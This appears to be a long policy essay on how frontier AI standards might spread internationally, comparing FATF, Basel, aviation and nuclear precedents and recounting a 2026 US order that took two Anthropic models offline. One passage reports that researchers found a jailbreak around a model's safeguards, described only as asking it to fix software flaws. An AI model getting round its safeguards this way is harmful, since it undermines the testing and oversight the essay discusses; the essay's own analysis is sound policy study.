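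Brazil's AI bill is stricter than EU law on copyright because it would make companies pay for protected works they use to train commercial AI. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports the industry's warning that training might move abroad. That is a risk if the duty to pay depends on where training takes place. If it depends on selling in Brazil, moving training would not avoid the payments, though a company might decide that the Brazilian market is not worth them.

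Unlike the EU's AI Act, Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets no fines for developers and relies on official guidance and companies' cooperation. A Japanese company that sells in Europe still has to follow the EU's Act there, so EU rules can spread through companies even if Japan doesn't adopt them.

American states have borrowed more from each other than from the EU. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that state laws "align with international approaches", and both California and the EU do ask for safety frameworks and incident reports. One may have copied the other, or both may have taken the idea from the companies' own policies. Lehane hopes that Congress will adopt the states' approach, and that it will then become the basis for a global framework led by the United States.

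### American documents abroad

Foreign governments already use some voluntary American documents. Italy based its 2015 national cybersecurity framework on NIST's. Singapore and Japan have each worked with NIST to map their AI guidance onto NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. A mapping shows a company which parts of the two documents correspond, so it can reuse work done for one on the other, but it doesn't require either government to accept the other's results.

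CAISI's work on testing frontier models is newer. NIST's draft on measuring uplift is still open for comment, so no government could have adopted a final version. CAISI is also tasked with promoting American interests, so foreign regulators would probably trust the finished method more if NIST published the evidence behind it.

OpenAI's June blueprint would give other governments somewhat more to rely on. Congress would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would have to publish the findings and say how they responded. But CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A regulator in Chile could read the findings but would still have to decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

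The blueprint also suggests that US agencies should refuse to use frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This may be the easiest American rule for a small state to copy. Chile could apply the same condition to its own purchases and recognise CAISI's evaluations, which would require a short procurement rule but no testing laboratory of its own. Chile would then depend on CAISI to choose the right tests, and the rule would protect only the government's own systems.

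### The 2022 forecast and what happened

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI Act was then a proposal with no special rules for general-purpose models, though they noted that legislators might add some. They tentatively expected both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the law.

| Forecast in 2022 | By December 2026 |
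|---|---|
| Companies would sell some EU-compliant high-risk products, such as medical devices, outside Europe | Too early to judge, because the EU postponed the duties |
| Developers of general-purpose models might build in EU requirements from the start | Most leading US developers signed the Code, but may have changed little |
| Other countries would adopt laws inspired by the EU's | South Korea did in part; Brazil's bill has stalled; Japan chose another approach |
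| A "Washington effect" was unlikely, because US law would not be stricter than the EU's | Correct for federal law |
| California's rules might shape federal ones | New York and Illinois followed California; Congress has not |

The forecast has been fairly accurate about laws, but its main claim about products has not yet been tested. Its reasoning about Washington, as summarized, depended on how strict American rules would be. It was right by that measure, but in June 2026 the United States affected foreign users by cutting off supply, which did not require a standard.

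European leaders do not seem to rely on the Brussels effect alone. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Bradford's theory predicts that the EU will seek cooperation where market forces do not spread its rules widely enough.

### Would Chinese developers follow an American standard?

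According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, Hassabis's plan gives foreign companies only one incentive to submit to American approval, which is access to the US market. A Chinese developer that earns little there has a small *R* and would lose little by leaving. Its government may also object. China responded to the June discussion of a US-led forum by calling for an organisation open to all countries.

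Published weights weaken the incentive further. After DeepSeek's launch in January 2025, authorities in 13 jurisdictions opened investigations, and Italy banned the app within 72 hours. But CEPS (2026) points out that anyone could still download the weights. A developer that gives its model away loses few users when it leaves a market. American authorities could put more pressure on Hugging Face, a US company, than Italy could, but people would still share copies by other means.

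However, published weights are the hardest AI product to divide by country, because a developer cannot publish a file for Americans and keep everyone else from downloading it. If the developer removes dangerous knowledge before release, users everywhere get the safer file, though they can still retrain it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the EU Code encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because monitoring is difficult afterwards. It also finds no common industry standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

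Testing a model with public weights does not require the developer's cooperation. CAISI was able to evaluate DeepSeek's models this way, and it published the results in September 2025. Such a test can warn buyers, but it comes after the weights are released and cannot undo the release.

Customers in other countries may have more influence on Chinese developers than the US market does. If Indonesia and Brazil bought only models that had passed a published test for biological uplift, DeepSeek would have a reason to run the test without applying to an American body. Bradford also notes that companies sometimes adopt strict rules to win customers' trust. NIST could still develop the test, but a Chinese company would find it much easier to accept as an ISO standard that China's national body had voted on.

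## How did standards led by a few countries spread in other fields?

Some of the most widely followed international standards began in much smaller groups than ISO, where China's national body would have a vote on a test method. Supporters of a US-led AI body often cite these cases. Altman named aviation safety, international finance and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) adds two financial bodies, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee. Hassabis's model, FINRA, is less useful because it is a domestic body and never had to win over foreign governments.

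### Money laundering and the public list

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in July 1989 to keep drug money out of the financial system. Its 16 members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. Within a year they had agreed on 40 recommendations, and in 1991 FATF began to monitor whether its members were following them, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). The recommendations, which are not law, tell governments, for example, to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

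Most countries still aren't members of the FATF. The Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force* puts the membership at 40. Other countries take part through nine regional bodies, whose members accept the same recommendations and the same kind of evaluation. Members and non-members together form a network of more than 200 jurisdictions.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how a FATF evaluation works. A team of about five experts in law, finance and policing collects documents and then visits the country for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report and settle the final wording. Three times a year, they publish a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those that have made too little progress or are not cooperating.

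FATF first named countries in 2000, eleven years after its founding, and listed 23 of them over two years. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the black list. Bulgaria had been on the grey list even though it belongs to both NATO and the EU, so an alliance with the leading members does not keep a country off it.

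If grey-listing works, it works through foreign banks, although it does not forbid them or anyone else to do business with a listed country. A bank in Ghana that wants to make payments in dollars usually needs an account with a larger bank abroad. If FATF adds Ghana to the grey list, the larger bank's compliance software may mark the country as riskier and require more checks on each payment. The larger bank may even decide that the account is no longer worth keeping.

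### Does listing hurt, and does it reduce crime?

Researchers disagree about how much financial harm FATF's lists do. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that many more countries passed laws against terrorist financing as a result. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in money coming into gray-listed countries. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, by the law firm White & Case, puts the average fall at 7.6 percent of GDP. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets enforce FATF's rules this way at all.

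The newest study, by Lagarda and Verastegui, covers 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. They compared each country's financial flows shortly before and after its listing. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percent of quarterly GDP at the time of listing. For a country that produces $10 billion in a quarter, that is $120 million to $140 million. The effect almost disappeared when they repeated the comparison with false listing dates, chosen from other days on which FATF had published its lists. Across all their methods, including separate estimates that average over the quarters around a listing, the largest fall was 2.6 percent. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss.

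This is better evidence than a comparison of listed and unlisted countries, which differ in many other ways. It still doesn't settle the question, because the estimates in this literature depend heavily on which countries the researchers include. An analysis that requires complete economic data for every country can exclude most of the listed ones. There is also reason to expect a small effect, because banks can buy detailed reports on individual customers, which are more informative than a list of countries.

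The lists could change laws even if they do little financial harm, because a finance minister who believes that listing will drive investors away has reason to act without waiting to see whether it does. FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012.

The laws have achieved much less in practice. Of 120 countries that FATF and its regional bodies had evaluated, 97 percent had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. About half had adequate rules on disclosing who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. FATF itself complained of a "tick box" approach. People may also have rerouted some payments through informal channels or cryptocurrency, which Lagarda and Verastegui could not measure.

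An AI body could copy the evaluations and lists fairly easily. It would have more trouble finding something like dollar payments, which nearly every country needs and a few large banks control. Advanced chips, cloud computing and the best American models come closest. But closed models are easier to replace than dollar accounts, because a country that loses access to them can download an open model, though usually a somewhat weaker one.

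FATF judges governments, while the proposed AI bodies would mostly judge models or companies. An AI list that followed FATF's method would name countries that host frontier developers without supervising them properly. The United States would be an obvious candidate because it has no binding federal safety standard, but a US-led body seems very unlikely to publish a list that named it.

### Bank capital and national regulators

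The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a slightly larger set of rich countries than the G7, founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt had disrupted currency markets, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. Brookings mistakenly writes that the G7 created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee had been working for more than 30 years by then, and the crisis was the hardest test of its standards.

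The Basel Committee's best-known standard, the 1988 Basel accord, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank with $1 billion in ordinary loans to companies needed $80 million of it. The committee has no power to punish banks, so each country's regulator wrote the rule into its own requirements. By the 1990s, virtually every country with internationally active banks had adopted it, including many that had no seat on the committee.

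Countries outside the committee adopted the rule partly because it gave their banks credibility abroad. Not adopting it was also risky, because under minimum standards the committee issued in 1992, a country could refuse to let a foreign bank open a branch if the bank's home regulator did not supervise it adequately. Members faced less pressure. In 2014 the committee graded the EU's version of its newer rules "materially non-compliant", and little happened as a result.

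The accord changed how banks calculated capital nearly everywhere, but it did not prevent the crisis of 2007 to 2009. BIS says the banks entered the crisis with too much debt and too little money available at short notice. Regulators had contributed to the trouble by letting banks measure their own risks. From 1996 banks could use internal models to estimate losses from changes in market prices, and the 2004 revision extended this to loans. Banks with similar assets calculated very different levels of risk, and by the height of the crisis many people no longer believed the reported capital ratios.

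In 2017 the committee limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own model. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $1 billion, the bank's model can now reduce them to $725 million at the lowest. The committee set this general limit more than twenty years after it allowed internal models.

Frontier AI is more like banking than aviation in this respect, because developers already run most of the tests on their own systems. Under Hassabis's plan, they would also help design the official tests. A lab that can choose how hard to look for a dangerous ability can honestly report a low result, much as a bank could choose a model that made its loans look safe. As in banking, the remedy would be a simple outside test that the developer's own results could not override.

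The 1988 accord also shows that regulators don't need a perfect measure to begin. Its 8 percent capital minimum was a round number, and its risk weights were crude. A computing threshold for AI is similarly crude. But bank regulators could check accounts against decades of loan losses, and no comparable record exists for frontier models.

### Aviation: recognition and ratings

Aviation had broad membership almost from the start. The United States invited other governments to Chicago in 1944, and 52 states signed the convention that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. The Soviet Union did not attend and joined only in 1970. International aviation grew without it for more than twenty years. This may encourage people who want to start an AI body without China, but the comparison is limited because Soviet aircraft were not the main competitors of the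 American ones that most of the world's airlines flew.

Under the convention, members must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates, as long as the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. If a country falls short, other members may turn its aircraft away. ICAO audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but has no inspectors who can ground a plane.

The United States gave countries a stronger incentive to follow ICAO standards. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated whether other countries' aviation authorities meet them. If an authority fails, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights as their own. Mexico had the lower rating from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time its airlines couldn't add flights to their most important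 foreign market, although the FAA had rated the Mexican regulator and not the airlines.

Flying has become far safer since the 1940s. ICAO's standards and the American ratings probably contributed, but better engines, navigation and training did too, and their effects are hard to separate. A US-led AI body could borrow aviation's division of work, in which ICAO members agreed on the standard together and the United States used its market to enforce it. Hassabis's plan would have the American body both set the standard and enforce it.

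### The 737 MAX and trust in a lead regulator

Aviation authorities used to let the country that certified an aircraft take the lead in deciding whether to ground it. CAPA, an aviation research firm, calls this a "gentlemen's agreement". It broke down in March 2019 over an American aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX 8 had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, although it had historically followed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Oman Observer's *China's 737 move shows growing global aviation clout* (2019). Chinese airlines had 97 MAX 8s. FlightGlobal observed that people could still just about ignore China's decision or attribute it to politics.

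The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 only after Europe and Canada had acted. AIN's *EASA Suspends Boeing 737 Max Operations In and To Europe* (2019) reported that the EU's aviation safety agency suspended all flights of the MAX 8 and MAX 9 on the evening of 12 March. Canada followed the next morning. The FAA had repeated that it saw no safety problem, and its acting head said on 12 March that there was no basis for grounding the aircraft. When the FAA grounded it later on 13 March, he cited new information from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

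The other regulators could act so quickly because they had deferred to the FAA out of habit and had never given up the legal power to close their own airspace. They also had experts who could form a view, and some evidence that did not come from Boeing or the FAA. Canada's transport minister, for instance, pointed to satellite data suggesting that the two flights had followed similar paths.

The FAA's close relationship with Boeing made the damage to the agency's reputation worse. The FAA had left much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. This is common in aviation, because the manufacturer has most of the engineers who understand the design, but it looked much worse after two crashes. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. Europe cleared it in January 2021, after its own review, and China in December 2021.

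Europe and Canada went on accepting most of the FAA's work on other aircraft, but they checked more for themselves. A lead regulator can apparently keep its role after a serious mistake if other regulators know how to check its work and can reject individual approvals.

CAISI would start with a weaker reputation than the FAA had in 2019, since it has no comparable record and is also charged with promoting American AI. Other governments would depend on the AI developer for evidence even more than they depend on an aircraft manufacturer. Airlines and regulators can examine a wreck, and satellites track aircraft in flight, but if an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the developer may hold the most important logs. A ban would also be less effective than grounding an aircraft, because a banned model could keep running on private computers in Paris, where a plane overhead would be seen.

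### Nuclear energy: technology in exchange for inspection

The IAEA comes closest to what Altman proposes, because it also offered access to a technology in return for following rules. President Eisenhower suggested such an agency to the UN in December 1953. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries then negotiated its statute, and it began work in 1957. Its job was to help countries use nuclear energy for power, medicine and research, and to make sure they did not use this help for military purposes.

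At first the IAEA inspected only particular projects and materials. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, kept their weapons and promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

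The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because each wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small and worried about what the other's allies might build. The inspections would also fall mainly on other countries, so neither superpower had to open its own arsenal. They submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, even though they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War.

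A country that breaks its agreement can lose nuclear supplies, and the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The results have been mixed. The board reported North Korea in 1993, but the country later announced it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites the country had declared, so they missed a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then obtained wider inspection rights from many countries.

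In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. Military alliances are part of the reason, since countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building a bomb, but very few experts would say inspections made no difference.

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they are looking for. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed to make a bomb. If a plant received 500 kilograms, shipped 480 and has 12 left, inspectors know that 8 are missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors could not detect the theft by checking what is left. Advanced chips are easier to count, but inspectors could not tell from a count what the chips are computing, and any inspection scheme for AI would have to deal with that.

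The political bargain is even harder to copy, because a rule on frontier AI would apply mainly to companies in the United States and China. The two strongest countries would be accepting inspection themselves instead of imposing it on others. They might more easily agree to keep dangerous models away from everybody else. That deal would be quite similar to the nuclear one, and other countries would have good reason to complain that the leaders had written the rules for their own benefit.

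The supplier would also have to be reliable. SiliconANGLE notes that the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline and that Anthropic restored it less than three weeks later, at the start of July 2026. The interruption was short, but a ministry that had accepted inspections in exchange for access would want a treaty right to the model, like the one countries have to peaceful nuclear technology.

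### Which features frontier AI has

| | Money laundering | Bank capital | Aviation | Nuclear energy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chokepoint | Dollar payments | Permission to open branches abroad | Landing rights in large markets | Nuclear fuel and equipment | Chips, cloud services and closed models, but not published weights |
| Countable material | No | Money, on paper | Aircraft | Uranium and plutonium | Chips, but not copies of a model |
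| Something to inspect | Laws, records and prosecutions | A bank's accounts | A fixed design | Plants and stockpiles | A fixed version of a model, if the developer allows it |
| Settled testing methods | No | Partly | Yes, for the most part | Yes, for declared material | Not yet |

FATF's recommendations spread to more than 200 jurisdictions even though it had no physical material to count and no settled way to test a country's system. A chokepoint, or even a widespread belief in one, seems to be enough to make governments pass laws, but it does much less to make those laws work. Nuclear inspectors could find missing plutonium because they had a reliable way to measure it, while FATF's evaluators mostly found that governments had adopted the right rules but were applying them badly. An AI body founded before reliable tests exist could well end up the same way, with certificates in many countries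 but little effect on what the models can do.

### Should the G7 accept the companies' offer?

On 1 July 2026, two weeks after the lunch in Évian, Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the companies' proposal for common standards, but change it so that governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. Without these changes, it said, the result would be "only a suggestion".

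Brookings regards the proposal as self-serving but useful. The companies want one set of rules because differing national rules would break up their market, and Amodei had asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". In return for common rules, Brookings wants the standards to cover how companies behave as well as how their models perform. The standards might give smaller developers fair access to computing power and require audits of the companies' conduct. Brookings thinks purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be doing something.

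The precedents support the argument about enforcement, but they also show that a standard doesn't have to be binding when an international body writes it. Neither the Basel Committee nor FATF can legally compel anyone. National regulators later made Basel's rules binding, which they could do because they already had legal power over banks. The G7 could likewise agree on a voluntary text for frontier AI first, but each government, including the US, would then need a law that lets its regulator enforce it.

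Brookings is probably too confident when it writes that failing to comply with FATF standards "meant blacklisting in the financial markets". Studies differ on how strongly markets react to a listing, and Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years without giving in. This kind of pressure works best on countries that have a lot to lose and are willing to change.

These examples offer little support for including civil society. Finance officials run FATF, and central banks and supervisors run the Basel Committee. Both became influential without giving consumer groups or charities a vote. That may even have made agreement easier, because officials from similar institutions often see problems similarly. But they can also share blind spots, as the Basel Committee's members learned in the 2008 financial crisis after letting banks measure their own risks.

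Outside groups would have more to contribute on AI. A patients' organisation may know how a medical model fails in ordinary use, and independent researchers can test published claims without relying on a lab's funding. It is harder to say whether these groups should also have votes. Brookings proposes that industry and civil society write the behavioural standards together, under government oversight. It does not say who would choose the civil society groups, or what would happen if they and the companies could not agree.

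## What would make a standard-setter legitimate?

Whether a patients' organisation should have a vote on AI standards depends on what entitles anyone to set rules for other people. Foreign governments faced that question on 12 June 2026, when a US order they had no say in cut off their citizens' access to two of the most capable AI models.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

A standard-setter's legitimacy can mean that it has the right to make rules for others, or that those others believe it does. A body that AI companies secretly controlled could keep the public's trust for years without deserving it, and an honest body could lose that trust over a false rumour. Philosophers mostly write about the right, while opinion surveys measure the belief. A standard-setter that cannot punish anyone depends heavily on others believing that it has the right to make rules.

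Compliance with a standard-setter's orders is weak evidence that it is legitimate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would obey the June order, but that the government's action fell short of a transparent, fair and clear process grounded in technical facts.

Being competent doesn't give a standard-setter the right to rule. If Britain's AI Security Institute were the best tester in the world, Peru would have good reason to read its results, but Britain would still have no authority to decide which models Peruvians may use.

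Consent counts for more, but it can mean little. A country that joined Altman's forum because its hospitals would otherwise lose their software would have had no real alternative. A government can also agree to things its people would reject, especially if they can't vote it out.

### Criteria for global institutions

The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed the best-known test of whether an international body has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, look for a middle ground between two views. One is that the consent of states is enough. The other, which they call unrealistic, holds global institutions to the democratic standards of a national government. Their criteria are roughly these:

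- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
- Its conduct matches its own stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders enough reliable information to check its work, and they can contest its goals and the terms on which it answers for them.

An institution can be legitimate without fully meeting every substantive criterion, but the more of them it meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim. People who find a legitimate institution flawed should try to reform it without obstructing it in the meantime. Keohane later adapted the standards for situations "lacking both strong government and genuine democratic publics", which fairly describes world politics.

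The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made a simpler distinction. Rulers can gain legitimacy from participation, when their decisions respond to what the people they govern want, and from results, when their decisions solve those people's common problems. The UN's Global Dialogue has plenty of participation but few results. A good American testing programme could get results without participation, for example by protecting people in Chile who never had a vote on it. Scharpf thought the institutions that make participation work are weak or missing beyond the nation state, which seems to favour the programme that gets results.

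But it is very hard to tell whether a disaster has been prevented. If nobody uses a frontier model to make a pathogen in the next five years, the tests may have worked, or nobody may have tried. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds another category, the quality of the process between participation and results, which covers efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. Outsiders can judge these from the first day, without waiting to find out whether a disaster happens.

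### The argument for American leadership

The case for letting the United States set the standard has three premises:

1. Most of the leading developers are subject to US law.
2. Effective rules require somebody who can test models expertly and enforce the results.
3. Delay is dangerous, because AI improves faster than governments negotiate.

US law does not reach every developer, as noted in the first premise. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. Supporters can reply that new dangerous abilities usually appear first in American labs, and that a test is most useful when an ability first appears.

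Critics can also object that jurisdiction over a company gives no right to govern its foreign customers. This objection is weak when a rule treats all customers alike, because every country regulates its own exporters, and nobody thinks Germany needs Brazil's permission to recall a car. It is stronger when a rule applies only to foreigners.

The United States has an advantage in expertise, since its national laboratories know things about weapons that few other governments know. But technical expertise can't settle how much risk is acceptable, and people in other countries would bear part of that risk. The United States also has the power to enforce standards on its developers, but it has not passed a federal law that binds them. Supporters would say it is still a better choice than an organisation without that power.

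The premise about delay is the strongest. At the rate the UN's scientific panel estimates, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would grow 35-fold to 500-fold in three years, the time it took to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol. Critics may answer that an emergency justifies the United States in setting the first standard, but not in remaining the standard-setter afterwards. An American standard that expired after three years unless other countries endorsed it would meet this objection, but none of the proposals described so far includes such a clause.

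Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the United States should enforce a standard. Somebody else could write it, as ICAO's members do in aviation. Supporters could reply that AI tests change too quickly for this, perhaps every quarter under Hassabis's plan, and rely partly on classified knowledge. That is convincing for the test questions, but the acceptable level of risk doesn't need to change that often, so there is time to ask other countries about it.

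### The argument for a universal body

The case for giving the job to a body open to every state also rests on three premises:

1. The gravest risks of frontier AI fall on everyone.
2. People whom a decision affects are owed a say in it.
3. No state should judge its own companies.

The premise about risk is true of pathogens and cyberattacks but not of everything a standard might cover. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice in Finnish mainly harms people in Finland. A universal body could therefore limit itself to dangers that cross borders, which would also give governments less to disagree about.

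The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too broad if taken literally. American interest rates affect borrowers in Ghana, but hardly anybody thinks Ghana should vote on them. Defenders can narrow the principle to harms that are severe and that people can't avoid by their own choices. They can also point out that there are degrees of having a say. A country might get advance notice of a decision and the reasons for it, a right to be heard, or a vote. It is much easier to justify giving every country reasons than giving every country a vote.

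Giving a government a seat on a standard-setting body doesn't always give its people a say. If Belarus votes on a safety test, ordinary Belarusians probably had no part in the decision. No international body has solved this problem, and excluding Belarus wouldn't give its people a say either.

The objection to the third premise is that states regularly judge their own companies, and usually well enough. Foreign aviation regulators deferred to the American regulator for decades, until the 737 MAX crashes showed the danger. The US government has also been harsh with one of its own leading AI companies, which might seem to disprove favouritism. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence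 contractors from doing any business with it.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence for these measures "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge found the measures illegal and baseless, and that a narrower case was still pending in another court. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment. So a government can be biased against one of its companies as well as for another, and a foreign state relying on its verdicts would have to worry about both.

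The ruling also counts in America's favour, because a court struck down a decision by the president and the defence secretary. That would be unthinkable in many of the states that would belong to a universal body.

### The least demanding rule, and the authoritarian veto

A body that includes every country may struggle to agree on more than a minimum, as NYU CIC warned about the Global Dialogue. How serious the problem is depends on the voting rule.

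Suppose ten countries want a limit on how much a model may help novices with a dangerous procedure. Three would set the limit at 5 percentage points, three at 10, three at 20 and one at 40. Each would accept a looser limit than its own rather than have none, but would vote against a stricter one. If all ten must agree, the strictest limit that can pass is 40. If a two-thirds majority (seven votes) is enough, it is 20, and with a simple majority it is 10. Requiring consensus therefore lets the least demanding country set the limit, but a body can include every state without requiring them all to agree.

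However, an outvoted country may ignore the result. If that country is China or the United States, a limit of 10 could protect people less than a limit of 20 that both accept. A universal body could treat its standard as a minimum and let members set stricter ones at home.

Critics also say that universal bodies give authoritarian states a veto. This is true of the Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto, and it is true in practice of any body that works by consensus. Buchanan and Keohane avoid the problem by requiring consent only from democratic states. By their standard, an objection from Brazil would count against an AI body's legitimacy, but one from Belarus would not.

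That makes a coalition of democracies look attractive, but it would leave out China, which has the second-largest group of developers. One compromise would let every state see the evidence, speak and receive warnings, while a smaller group chose the tests. China would probably object to a lesser role, as would many democracies left out of the smaller group.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but it had more safeguards. Anthropic said the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

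Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

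Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither side is neutral, and the government published no technical evidence that might settle the matter.

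On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and agencies, all American, regained access (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic hopes the result can become a template for global coordination. A common scale would be useful, since the lack of one caused much of the trouble in June. But Amazon would be helping to write the scale for judging reports like its own, and foreign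 governments have no stated role in the work.

### Was the order lawful?

Lawyers had serious doubts about the letter's legal basis. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Commerce had never before used this second power against every foreigner.

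It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the software stays on American servers. Commerce said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department had none.

The Commerce Department often sends private letters like this about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented and says outsiders could not tell why the government had singled out Anthropic.

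Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded Commerce's powers. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane say in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that it dropped the case once access returned. That left open whether Commerce had the power to issue the order, and Commerce could issue another like it.

### How foreign governments reacted

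Britain lobbied for an exemption over the weekend after the order. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain is among the closest American allies and its officials had helped test the model, so other countries could hardly expect better treatment. The EU had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos 5, received an offer in early June and lost it days later.

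Few of the complaints were about regulating AI itself. Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called the response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's tech sovereignty commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). These governments could probably have accepted a shutdown that applied to everyone and came with reasons.

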